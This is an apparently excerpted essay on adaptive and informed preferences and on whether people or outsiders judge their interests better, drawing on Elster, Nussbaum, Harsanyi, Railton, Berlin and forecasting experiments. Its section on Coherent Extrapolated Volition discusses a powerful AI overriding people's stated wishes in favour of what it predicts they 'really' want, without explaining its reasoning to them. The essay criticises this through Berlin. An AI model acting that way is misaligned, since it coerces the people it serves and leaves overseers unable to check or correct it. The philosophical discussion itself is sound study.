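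Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences, like those of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, from other changes of mind. Suppose a farm labourer moves to the city reluctantly and a year later says he prefers it. If he has learned what city life offers, he will probably go on preferring it after he moves back to the farm. If he has merely got used to the city, he will get used to the farm again, and his preference is better evidence of where he lives than of which life suits him. Elster also distinguishes the fox from a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want only what he can get. The fox's wants change without his noticing, and they tend to change too much, so that he ends up wanting less than he could have had.

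Elster admits that he cannot define an autonomous want, but he suggests two tests. If someone knows they are free to do otherwise and still wants to do something, necessity has not shaped that want. And losing an option should not make a person reverse their ranking of any two options. To illustrate such a reversal, he imagines a free man who would rather be a civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, the man comes to prefer being a guard even to being a free civilian.

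Elster's main case is the Industrial Revolution. Suppose it raised people's wants faster than their incomes. The numbers in this table are invented but follow the pattern he describes.

| Total satisfaction | Village life | Early industrial life | Richer industrial life |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the wants people had in the village | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| With the wants people formed in industrial society | 30 | 60 | 90 |

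Industrialisation lowers the villagers' satisfaction from 80 to 60, yet they do not want to go back, because village life would now give them only 30. Comparing rankings alone gives no answer, since villagers prefer the village and industrial workers prefer industry. Adding up satisfaction favours the village over the early industrial town, but Elster rejects this conclusion. He thinks people gained autonomy when they stopped being resigned to their lot, and that a large gain in autonomy can outweigh a small loss of satisfaction.

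Elster concedes that his argument has a gap, because the new frustration may have come from inflated expectations, which a utilitarian could discount as irrational. A well-known study of American soldiers raises the same difficulty. It found more frustration about promotion in the services where soldiers had better chances of it. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive hopes. Elster suggests that it might instead show soldiers no longer playing down the value of promotion once it seemed attainable.

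The best reply to Elster is that a want may come from a lack of options and still be worth satisfying. A runner who loses a leg may take up the cello, come to love it and lose interest in running. Her preference fits the fable closely, but it would be absurd to tell her that her pleasure in music doesn't count. The origin of a preference is a reason to check what the person is missing, but not to ignore what they say. Checking matters most when someone could supply the missing option, as a government can with clean water.

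### Contentment among people with very little

Sen and Williams write in their introduction that someone living under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom. Elsewhere Sen cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows there generally had harder lives than widowers, yet only about one widow in forty described her health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers. Some of the widows may have been ill for so long that it felt normal, which would weaken Mill's premise that people know their own condition. Others may have known they were ill but seen no point in telling a stranger. In that case their answers were misleading, but Mill's premise would still hold for them.

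In *Women and Human Development*, Martha Nussbaum describes women she met in India. Villagers she met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh had been severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not consider themselves malnourished. Afterwards they petitioned the local government for clean water and electricity. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered at once, "We are cleaner now." Jayamma did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln for less pay, while her husband spent his wages on himself. She did not protest, because she knew that this was how things were. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who abused her, but later left him and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

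Nussbaum uses all these cases to argue that existing wants are a poor basis for political principles, but of these women, only the villagers clearly misjudged their interests. They lacked information about their own bodies, so a nurse with a weighing scale could know better than they did. Vasanti had always thought the abuse painful and bad, but she lacked the idea that it violated her rights, and she may also have had nowhere to go. Jayamma may have stayed silent because she accurately judged how little complaining would achieve.

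Nussbaum rejects two extreme positions. Subjective welfarism counts all existing preferences equally, so under it Jayamma's wages are acceptable because she accepts them. Platonism relies on an independent argument about what is good for people and gives no weight to what they want, so it leaves out what they have learned from experience. Nussbaum instead proposes a list of central capabilities, which are things everyone should be able to do or be. A government that follows it makes clean water available but does not force anyone to wash.

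Critics of this kind of feminism ask what entitles its supporters to tell other women what is good for them. Nussbaum can point out that the villagers are happy with the changes and would not choose to go back. They have now lived both ways, so their opinion deserves weight. Ten's worry about people who approve of whatever shaped their values also applies, since the programme set out to change what the villagers expected. That worry is small for clean water, which prevents disease whatever people have been taught, but it would be larger if the programme had taught the villagers how to run their marriages.

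### Bargains that look like preferences

Serene Khader thinks outsiders often see adaptive preferences where there are none. According to a review of her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she reserves the label for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions unfavorable to flourishing, and that the person might give up after examining them and living in better conditions. Such preferences need not be irrational or unconscious.

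In one of Khader's examples, a woman has unprotected sex with her husband although he may infect her with HIV. She values her health, but she risks it because she has reason to think that refusing would anger him and that she would lose his income and her physical safety. An aid worker might wrongly conclude that she doesn't value her health or cannot stand up for herself. A course in self-esteem would be useless to her, and dangerous if it led her to refuse him before she had somewhere else to live. With money of her own or a place in a shelter, she would have less to lose by refusing.

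Khader also warns that outsiders may read a choice among bad options as a sign of what someone would choose from better ones, and may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. She wants aid agencies to start with a deliberately vague idea of flourishing and work out its details with the people they hope to help. The reviewer agrees that these are mistakes but asks why we should call a preference adaptive at all if it is reasonable and only the circumstances are bad. This objection seems right, and it would mean that genuine adaptive preferences are rarer than the early examples suggested. Khader admits that some people do not want to flourish even after discussion, and her method does not easily resolve such cases.

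Feminist theorists disagree about whether a woman who accepts abuse must be reasoning badly. According to the study *Adaptive Preferences*, some consider her irrational or lacking in autonomy, while others think accepting abuse can be a sound response to the alternatives she has. The study also surveyed lay opinions about a woman who endures domestic violence and found that people often attributed adaptive attitudes to her, though such a survey cannot settle which theorists are right.

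### Self-direction with other people's help

Seeing what others like them do may broaden what people want when bad conditions have narrowed it. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor in Ahmedabad who made videos with a women's organisation. Datania said that poor women who saw women like themselves employed as health workers on screen gained the confidence to learn about health too. The videos showed viewers a choice they had not thought was open to them, without telling them to take it.

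Feminist philosophers developed this idea as relational autonomy, which became the title of a 2000 collection edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar. Jennifer Nedelsky had argued in 1989 that relationships, rather than isolation, enable people to direct their own lives. Children learn to form opinions when adults listen and respond to them, and adults can lose the habit if a spouse ridicules everything they say. Mill could have accepted this, since he blamed custom and marriage law for much of women's apparent incapacity.

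A stronger version holds that some relationships are incompatible with autonomy, whatever the person thinks of them. Marina Oshana argued that someone who willingly submits to another's control is not autonomous, because she no longer has authority over her own life. Marilyn Friedman replied that a woman can live autonomously in a subservient role that she has reflected on and endorsed. Oshana is right that such a woman has little control over what happens to her, but that doesn't entitle outsiders to disregard her wishes, which would leave her with even less. If anything, it is a reason to make sure she can leave.

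Khader avoids the question by denying that adaptive preferences are failures of autonomy. She fears that calling them failures would encourage agencies to tell women to abandon their values. The reviewer objects that she infers what is true from what it would be respectful to say. The objection is fair, but Khader's fear also seems reasonable, because under soft paternalism someone found not to be autonomous can lose her protection against interference.

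### Outsiders have the same troubles

The criticisms bear on different parts of Mill's argument, and most of them also apply to anyone who might overrule a person.

| Criticism | What it weakens | How it applies to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| People sometimes act from duty | Concern, as an explanation of what people choose | They may mistake a duty for a taste |
| People do not choose all their ends | Knowledge, and any right to decide that rests on detached choice | They did not choose all their own ends either |
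| Wants shrink to fit the options | Knowledge, and the comparison when an outsider knows the missing options | They get used to what they are able to offer |
| Reasonable bargains look like bad preferences | None of Mill's claims | They see the choice but not the alternatives |
| Self-direction depends on other people | The right to decide, if support is missing | They learn little from someone who is afraid to talk to them |

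A doctor whose hospital has never been able to afford a certain drug may come to believe that it does little good. Her belief is itself a case of sour grapes, and her patients may adopt it. Outsiders can also benefit from other people's resignation. Elster points out that rulers benefit when their subjects want little, though he doubts that rulers can bring this about on purpose. Jayamma's husband knew her circumstances far better than any official did, but he benefited when she didn't complain, so his knowledge would not have made him a good judge of her interests.

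None of these critics counted how often outsiders choose better than people choose for themselves, so the comparison remains open. Their examples do suggest where each is likely to do well. The officials in Andhra Pradesh knew things about nutrition and sanitation that the villagers did not, and much the same information would have helped almost anyone living there. The aid worker in Khader's example also knows more than the wife about how HIV spreads, but she has to ask the wife what the husband would do if his wife refused him.

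## Defining real interests by correcting preferences, 1958 to 2004

If people's wishes can mislead them and outsiders can misjudge their interests, one remedy is to correct people's mistakes and then ask what they want. On this view, a person's informed preferences determine their interests. Henry Sidgwick considered the idea in 1874, and the philosopher David Sobel, in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), traces it partly to Mill, who compared two pleasures by asking people who had experienced both. Unlike the terms of Dworkin's imaginary insurance policies, an informed preference belongs to one person, so it can reflect whatever is unusual about them.

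Suppose Ana is eighteen, has places at a medical school and a conservatory, and says she wants to be a doctor. Her parents are doctors and have told her since she was small that medicine is the only serious work. Her grandfather died in hospital last month. She believes that one conservatory graduate in fifty makes a living from music, but the figure at hers is one in three. She plays the cello well and has never spent a day on a ward.

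### What would Ana want if she knew more?

The economist John Harsanyi separates manifest preferences, which show in a person's behaviour, from true preferences. Manifest preferences may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Economists later called a similar correction "purifying" preferences. Harsanyi still treats a person's own wants as the final test of what is good for them, a principle he calls preference autonomy. He thinks that when we say a man wants something bad for him, we can only mean that it conflicts with what he wants at a deeper level.

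Factual mistakes are the easy case. In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi imagines Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for a drug that would do nothing for him. Ron's informed preference is for the drug that works. Addiction is harder, because an addict may know all the facts and still be torn. Harsanyi would accept the addict's considered judgment. If the addict decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and shows he means it by seeking treatment, that is his informed preference, however often he gives in. If another addict weighs the facts just as carefully and decides to keep using the drug, Harsanyi accepts that too. Most dying patients presumably want painkillers, but Freud refused strong ones because he preferred to suffer and think clearly.

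To find Ana's true preference, we would correct her figure for musicians, wait for her grief to ease, and let her think. If she would then choose music, Harsanyi counts music as her true preference, even while the actual Ana is applying to medical school. She may still feel drawn to what her parents taught her, but she can decide against it, as the addict decides against his craving. Harsanyi also discards what he calls spurious preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day or a taste someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable.

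A person's true preferences can be nasty. If Ana wanted to become a surgeon mainly to humiliate her brother, she might still want that after careful thought. Harsanyi would then count the wish as a true preference but exclude it from social utility, the total that he thinks moral rules should increase. He reasons that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help that person hurt another. So he excludes malice, envy and sadism when deciding what others should help with, but not when deciding what the person really wants.

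The philosopher Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tests people's desires for things they want for their own sake, one desire at a time. He calls the test cognitive psychotherapy. According to Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. Ana would picture night shifts, patients who recover and patients who don't, failed auditions, and teaching scales to bored children to pay the rent. Only facts and logic may influence her, so nobody may use prestige, praise, rewards or relaxation. A cello teacher who told her it would be a shame to waste her gift would break this rule. A desire is irrational if it would not survive this treatment, and rational otherwise.

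Ana's desire to be a doctor might survive simply because she acquired it so early. Brandt noticed that some desires are learned so firmly in childhood that facts cannot remove them, and he accepted that his definition makes them rational. If Ana's desire to be a doctor is stronger than her love of the cello, his test favours medicine where Harsanyi's favours music. Sennett objects that Brandt's test also counts an alcoholic's desires as rational when he keeps drinking after losing his job, family and friends. He suggests that desires unaffected by facts might be neither rational nor irrational. This seems right, since a desire that doesn't respond to evidence has not passed any test of reason. But if both of Ana's desires are like that, she still has no answer.

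Both tests also have trouble with needs that exist only because a person lacks information. On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film and ought to look up the times. A fully informed version of that person would not want to look them up, because they would already know them. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids the problem by making the informed self an adviser. On his account, what is good for Ana is what a fully informed and rational Ana would want the actual Ana to want.

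The informed Ana knows that music would suit her, so she doesn't need a trial year. But suppose she also knows that the actual Ana, who has never seen a hospital ward, would wonder about medicine during every bad term and probably drop out. She might then want the actual Ana to defer both places, work as a hospital porter for a year and play in an amateur orchestra. Harsanyi could reach the same answer by asking what the informed Ana would choose for someone without her knowledge, but he would then be asking Railton's question.

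In Railton's own, simpler example, a dehydrated tourist named Lonnie is choosing between milk and water. As the blog Atheist Ethicist (2016) retells it, water would make him feel better and milk worse, whatever he believes or wants, and he can learn this by experience. Lonnie gets his evidence within hours and remains much the same person whichever he drinks, whereas Ana would wait decades for hers, and each career would change what she enjoys and admires.

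### Could anyone know what every life is like?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel calls the whole approach "unworkable". crazy88 and the co-author explain his argument that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make a person unable to experience another without bias. After forty years as a surgeon, for example, Ana might be unable to hear music as a cellist does. The most plausible remedy is for the adviser to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end.

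Sobel doubts that this would work. Remembering a life among dozens of others may be very different from living it, so the adviser could misjudge lives it had experienced. The process might also drive the adviser insane. And after so much knowledge and perfection, it might consider the actual Ana's life too limited to be worth living, as someone with a severe brain injury might despair when comparing life now with life before. That judgment would reflect the contrast between the two lives, and Ana's life could still be good.

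Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the adviser might not be a person at all. In his review of her paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts her cases with choosing an ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream does not change anyone's tastes, but choosing between sympathetic attention to others and resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Normally, only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate each life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that it would have no settled character from which to prefer one.

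Rosati asks why the actual person should listen to such an adviser, even if one were possible. For example, a woman without empathy might hurt her friends by freely listing their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand the hurt, and may therefore want her to stop. But that wish may mean as little to her as a chocolate lover's order would to someone who hates chocolate. Zhuang (2025) similarly argues in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that it is hard to explain why the wishes of an idealised self should have authority over the actual one.

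Rosati objects that the theory ties people to their current motives and so cannot help them decide what kind of person to be. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that people's ideals are among those motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, the adviser's advice connects with something she cares about, but if she has no such wish, Rosati's objection stands.

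Norlin thinks the objections apply only to *full* information. An adviser who knew everything Ana is capable of knowing would not have to live as a surgeon and as a cellist. This seems the best reply, because most of the benefit comes from modest corrections. Ana would make a much better decision if she learned the real figure for musicians and spent a fortnight on a ward, even if nobody could ever become fully informed. But modest corrections may leave her torn, in which case they do not define her interests.

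Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives another reason to limit the adviser's advice. The adviser cannot want Ana to want something that it would be irrational for her to want, so it can advise only what it could reliably get across to her. If the adviser knows that Ana would love composing for film but could not give her any reason to believe this, it cannot reasonably want her to set her heart on composing, even though composing may still be the best thing for her.

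Sobel also points out that Ana's outlook will change with age, so informed versions of her at twenty, forty and sixty may give conflicting advice. crazy88 and the co-author suggest that different versions of a person could form a kind of parliament, where they vote and trade. Suppose three versions of Ana rank three careers.

| Informed Ana at | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
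| 20 | Music | Medicine | Teaching |
| 40 | Medicine | Teaching | Music |
| 60 | Teaching | Music | Medicine |

Music beats medicine by two votes to one, medicine beats teaching by two to one, and teaching beats music by two to one. Whichever career we pick, a majority prefers another. Trading could break the deadlock if one version cared much more than the others, but we would then have to compare how strongly the different versions hold their wishes. crazy88 and the co-author recognise that there is no agreed way to do this.

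They defend the parliament as a way of finding out what is good for someone, and do not claim that its verdict makes something good. An imperfect procedure can therefore still be useful. The parliament also avoids the amnesia problem, since no member has to live more than one life. But no member can compare all the lives, and choosing members at random could fill the parliament with versions of the person whose lives had driven them mad.

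### Who chooses the corrections?

David Enoch argued in 2005 that theorists who correct desires have no good reason to do so. In Sobel's summary, Enoch compares a desire to a watch. We repair a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, repairing it would be pointless. Similarly, if Ana's desires make something good for her, it is unclear why we should correct them. The natural reason to correct them is that what is good for her does not depend on her desires, which are only evidence of it. Enoch suspects that theorists add corrections to get the answers they already believe.

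Sobel replies that information makes a person's desire for something reflect more accurately what that thing is like. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best would have them cleanse their palate between flavours, which need not favour any flavour. He adds that a theorist who wanted to rig the answer would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose results are so hard to predict.

His reply works well for facts. Ana wants medicine as she imagines it, and learning about wards and salaries gives her a desire about medicine as it is. The reply is weaker for the other corrections. Harsanyi consults Ana when she is calm, but by the summer she may have lost something she understood at her grandfather's bedside. Brandt bans praise, though many musicians first loved music because a teacher praised them. Someone has to decide which states of mind and influences distort a choice, and a theorist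 who distrusts strong feeling will decide differently from one who values it. The unpredictability that Sobel mentions is also a problem, because if nobody knows what the informed Ana would say, it is hard to contradict a person who claims to know.

Isaiah Berlin had described this danger in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his inaugural lecture at Oxford in 1958. He began with the ordinary wish to be one's own master. A man who fights his temper may think of his reason as his real self and his anger as an obstacle to it. Berlin thought the danger arose when others claimed to speak for that real self, or identified it with something larger, such as a church, a nation or a class. Rulers could then ignore what people said they wanted, or even torture them, in the name of what their real selves wanted. Rulers could also claim that their victims were free, because they were only making them do what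 they "really" willed.

Berlin accepted that coercing people is sometimes justified for ends they would pursue if they were more enlightened, such as public health, but he objected to denying that this is coercion. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a man would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses.

Suppose Ana's parents had favoured music and stopped her from enrolling in medicine. They might correctly predict that she would thank them at thirty, but they would still have prevented her from doing what she wanted at eighteen. Nothing in Harsanyi, Brandt or Railton implies otherwise. But Harsanyi's wording makes Berlin's mistake easier to commit, because someone could overrule everything Ana says and claim to be respecting her "preference autonomy". Harsanyi admits that we often lack reliable information about people's manifest preferences, and have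 even less about their true ones.

Harsanyi's theory also gives a reason to let Ana choose for herself. He assigns some value to free choice itself, and uses it to argue that morality should not regulate every minute of our lives. The same reasoning could apply to overruling someone's choice. If music is worth 80 to Ana, medicine 70, and choosing for herself 15, then letting her choose medicine gives her 85, while forcing her into music gives her 80. This still counts freedom as one benefit among others, so the result would reverse if music were worth over 15 more than medicine.

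### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a corrected preference as the goal for a machine much more capable than people. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, and that merely giving him box A would not really help him.

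The machine would work out what humanity as a whole would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if people had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes converged. Tarleton (2010) argues in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that this is better than programming in any particular moral theory, which would raise immediate ethical difficulties. A comment on crazy88's post adds a practical reason. Telling a chess program to make good moves is useless unless a good move is defined in terms the program can calculate. A machine could in principle model how a person decides, then replace the false beliefs in that model with its own more accurate ones. If someone reaches for a glass of bleach believing it to be water, correcting that belief in the model would show that the person wants water.

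Yudkowsky corrects desires as well as beliefs. In another example, Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect other people, but in fact he hates Steve. He also hopes one day to hate nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition because Fred would be horrified by it if he became the person he wishes to be. Harsanyi might have counted the hatred as a true preference and excluded it only afterwards. Like Beaulieu's reply to Rosati, Yudkowsky's correction relies on a person's own ideals, so it would do little to change someone who was content with his hatred.

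The proposal partly answers the earlier objections. When different future versions of a person would want different things, which Yudkowsky calls *spread*, he wants the machine to leave the options open. *Muddle* is his term for self-contradiction in a wish. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the corrected wish to the person now. It addresses Rosati's worry that an informed self might care about things that mean nothing to the actual one. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow. He thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not urging them to fill their lives with cheesecake. He generally wants a warning from a distant self to count for more than an instruction. Later in the essay, however, he doubts whether such rules belong in the machine's starting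 design.

Sobel's worry about an adviser who looks down on ordinary lives is harder to answer. crazy88 and the co-author think it probably still applies, since a greatly improved humanity might conclude that unimproved humanity would be better off dead.

Yudkowsky recognizes Berlin's problem in dealings between people. He says a friend should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, because people predict badly and are too fond of interfering with others for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky does not apply this rule to the machine. If a genie warns Fred that a wish is deadly but grants it because he insists, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between that and shooting Fred. Better prediction would remove one of the friend's reasons for restraint, but by Berlin's standard a machine that acted against Fred's will would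 still be coercing him.

One correspondent, whose questions Yudkowsky printed in the essay, worried that because the machine combines everybody's wishes, 80 per cent of corrected humanity might vote to deprive the other 20 per cent of any say. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility". He refused to rule it out with a list of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone, and he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. He proposed as a safeguard a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he recognised that a judge might reject a good future because it was unfamiliar, just as an American from 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000.

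The programmers would still influence the result, as Yudkowsky admitted, since "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." If the first design failed, he would allow them about three attempts. Choosing freely among three outcomes gives a person log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, while choosing among sixteen gives four. This limit on attempts restricts how long they could keep trying designs until one gave an answer they liked, but it does not restrict the influence of their views on what counts as knowing more or thinking better, which shape the design before the first attempt.

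Yudkowsky gave two reasons why the machine should not simply give each person what that person's own corrected self would want. A collective system could later decide to become an individual one, but an individual system could never change the basic rules that its programmers had chosen. He also feared that infants, judged by their present minds alone, might not want to grow into ordinary people. These reasons support caution about the starting design, but they do not show that what most of corrected humanity wants is good for Ana, whose own informed preference might be unusual. He did expect the system to set a few background rules rather than manage people's lives, in which case Ana would still choose her own career.

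He also thought the machine should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they might stop working out their own philosophies and defer to it. He said its conclusions had no moral authority and he would feel no obligation to agree with them. But a friend who has to persuade Fred learns from Fred's objections, and a machine that acts without explaining itself would give him no argument to object to. Only the Last Judge could check the machine's prediction before it took effect.

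The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says the two main problems are that such a system would be extremely difficult to build and that human values might not converge. It also says that Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost at once. He called only the essay obsolete, because he had confused a procedure for asking what people want with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He still defended the procedure, though he said he might scrap it in 2005.

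Yudkowsky was hopeful that people's corrected preferences would converge, because he thought many disagreements came from factual mistakes and poor reasoning. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side in a conflict hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. This may be true of wars, but it is less convincing about how to live, because Harsanyi's two addicts know the same facts, think equally carefully and still want different things. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, and said that the machine should then shut down safely instead of forcing an answer.

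## Experiments on how well people and outsiders judge, 1990s to now

Researchers can ask people what they expect, watch what they choose and find out how they feel later, although nobody can observe what Ana would want if she knew everything. Since the 1990s, psychologists and economists have done this for snacks, pensions, gym memberships and careers, supplying some of the evidence that Hart's five conditions lacked. They have less often tested the relatives, gift-givers and rule-makers who choose for other people, though Mill's claim compares how well people judge their own interests with how well outsiders do.

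### Inconsistency and error

A person is inconsistent if they choose differently when nothing they care about has changed. They make an error if a choice or prediction fails by a standard they accept. Suppose a man would buy a red bicycle on a sunny day and a blue one on a dull day. He is inconsistent, because the weather on the day he buys makes no difference to the years of cycling afterwards. But we can't tell which choice would be bad, and if both bicycles suit him equally well, neither would be. If he buys the red one because he thinks it will fit in his lift, and it doesn't, he has made an error. Anyone who wants to overrule him for his own good has to find an error and know which choice is mistaken.

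For *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered a week later. The employees chose between fruit and less healthy snacks such as chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. Half chose late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, and half chose straight after lunch. Within each half, some expected delivery in the late afternoon and some after lunch.

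Current hunger affected what people ordered for the following week. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin reprinted the percentages in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). Among employees who expected a late-afternoon delivery, 78 per cent of those who chose while hungry picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56 per cent of those who chose after lunch. Both groups were ordering for the same time of day, so the gap probably reflects a passing desire, one of Hart's conditions. People did partly allow for how hungry they would be, since only 26 per cent of those who chose after lunch picked an unhealthy snack when the delivery would also come after lunch.

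The experiment shows that some employees misjudged next week's appetite, but it doesn't show that the hungry ones ordered too much chocolate or that the healthy choice was the right one. The hungry employees who expected to be hungry again knew best how they would feel when the food arrived. If we take their choices as the standard, the employees who had just eaten ordered too much fruit.

When the snacks arrived, the researchers let everyone choose again, and far more people took the unhealthy ones. Read and van Leeuwen explain such switches with a standard model in which people give extra weight to immediate outcomes. In their example, a person counts later satisfaction at half its value. A virtuous option yields 25 units of satisfaction at once and 200 later, while a tempting one yields 100 at once and 100 later.

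| When the person will have it | Virtuous option | Tempting option |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 25 + half of 200 = 125 | 100 + half of 100 = 150 |
| Later | half of 225 = 112.5 | half of 200 = 100 |

The person plans to have the fruit and then takes the chocolate, without forgetting or misunderstanding anything. If every moment of life counts equally, the fruit is better by 225 to 200, and switching is a mistake. But these figures are invented, and nobody measured how satisfied the employees were afterwards. The experiment shows only that their choices were inconsistent, like the noon and midnight requests to the phone blocker.

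People's choices about pension saving are more inconsistent still, and much more is at stake. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a big American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Fewer than half of recent recruits had joined when they had to sign up themselves, compared with 86 per cent under the new rule. Many of those enrolled automatically also kept the company's default contribution rate and fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen.

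Employees were free to join or stay out under both rules, so their behaviour can't reveal one settled view about saving. The result fits Hart's point about insufficient reflection, since someone who does nothing may not have thought about pensions. But it doesn't show how many people should have joined. Some of those enrolled automatically may have had expensive debts to pay off first, and some would have saved more if the company had not suggested a low rate.

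Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2011), in *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, found a clear case of error among employees over 59½ whose employers added money to their savings and who could make withdrawals without penalty. Even an employee who wanted cash now could collect the employer's contribution and withdraw it. Yet 36 per cent saved too little to get the full contribution, and on average they gave up 1.6 per cent of their annual pay. Ordinary preferences about saving don't make that sensible, though a strong dislike of paperwork might. Explaining to employees what they were losing had very little effect, which is a problem for Mill's argument because he relied on advice to correct such mistakes.

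In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, a Swedish group (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people notice when they don't get what they chose. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. People caught no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. When they missed one, they gave reasons for the choice, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had.

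The original choices may have been good. The error was in the explanations, so the study weakens the case for checking a choice by asking the person to justify it. It is weaker evidence on whether people know what they want when the options differ as much as tablets and surgery, because a patient would notice getting the one they hadn't chosen.

### Predicting how one will feel

If people's interests depend on their feelings, they have to predict how they will feel to judge those interests well. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked people to predict their general happiness after various events on a scale from 1 to 7, then compared the predictions with reports from people who had lived through those events.

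| Situation | Average prediction | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| Six months into a new relationship | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Two months after a break-up | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| One to five years after getting tenure | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| One to five years after being refused tenure | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Six to ten years after being refused tenure | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| One month after their candidate lost an election | 4.1 | 5.3 |

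People exaggerated how long bad events would hurt, but their predictions about new relationships and about how they would feel long after a tenure decision were close. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people forget how good they are at consoling themselves. Texans who had voted against George Bush for governor in 1994 had a higher opinion of him a month after he won, before he took office, though they had not expected their opinion to improve.

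In the break-up and tenure studies, one group predicted how they would feel and a different group reported how they felt. The students who predicted had never been through a break-up, and they may have been the people who would take one hardest. Only seven of the academics who replied had been refused tenure in the previous five years. In the election study, the same voters predicted and reported, but the researchers reached only 25 of the original 57.

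Levine, Lench and colleagues argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that much of the apparent error in people's predictions of their feelings comes from how researchers ask the question. Three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, they asked students how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. Just after he won, they asked some students how happy they were in general and others how happy they were about the result. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, were much happier in general than they had predicted, but just as unhappy about the result as they had predicted. Across supporters of both candidates, predictions correlated at 0.89 with feelings about the result and at 0.30 with general happiness.

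A further study suggests why people's predictions of their feelings don't match their later reports. Levine and colleagues asked students how happy they would feel "in general" after an election, and at least three quarters took this to mean how happy they would feel when they thought about the result. If people interpret the question differently afterwards, their answers will not match, however well they know themselves.

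The figure of 0.89 is less impressive than it looks because it combines students who were pleased by the result with students who were dismayed. An outsider who knew only how each student meant to vote could have predicted much of the difference between the two groups. A reply, *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), objects that Levine and colleagues' review of earlier research also left out many studies that contradict them and miscoded others.

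Even if Levine and colleagues are right, some decisions depend on the forecast that people find harder. Someone buying a concert ticket mainly needs to predict how they will feel at the concert. An academic deciding whether to give up their evenings for ten years to pursue tenure needs to predict how happy they will be on an ordinary day, when they may not be thinking about tenure. To predict that, they need to know how often they would think about being denied tenure, as well as how much it would hurt when they did.

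Most decisions are smaller than these. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) had 209 people in Australia predict each evening how they would feel the next day, then asked them up to nine times that day how they felt. On a scale from 0 to 100, people overestimated good feelings by about 3 points and bad ones by about 6. Their forecasts for a whole week were worse, overestimating bad feelings by 16 points. In a second study, 69 people named each morning the thing they were least looking forward to. It turned out slightly less unpleasant than they expected, by 0.16 on a five-point scale.

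Moeck and colleagues distinguish predicting the level of enjoyment correctly from predicting the order correctly, and an earlier meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling found that people are better at the order. The order is enough for many choices. If someone expects a party to score 80 and an evening at home 60, but the true scores would be 60 and 50, they still choose correctly. The exaggeration matters if the party costs money, because they may pay for 20 points of extra enjoyment and get 10.

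The new evidence on order is positive but modest. When people in the Australian study expected tomorrow to be 10 points better than usual, it was on average under 3 points better. Everyday forecasts like these are still useful, and Moeck and colleagues reasonably call them fairly accurate. But nobody in either study had to choose between two days, and no friend or doctor made forecasts for comparison.

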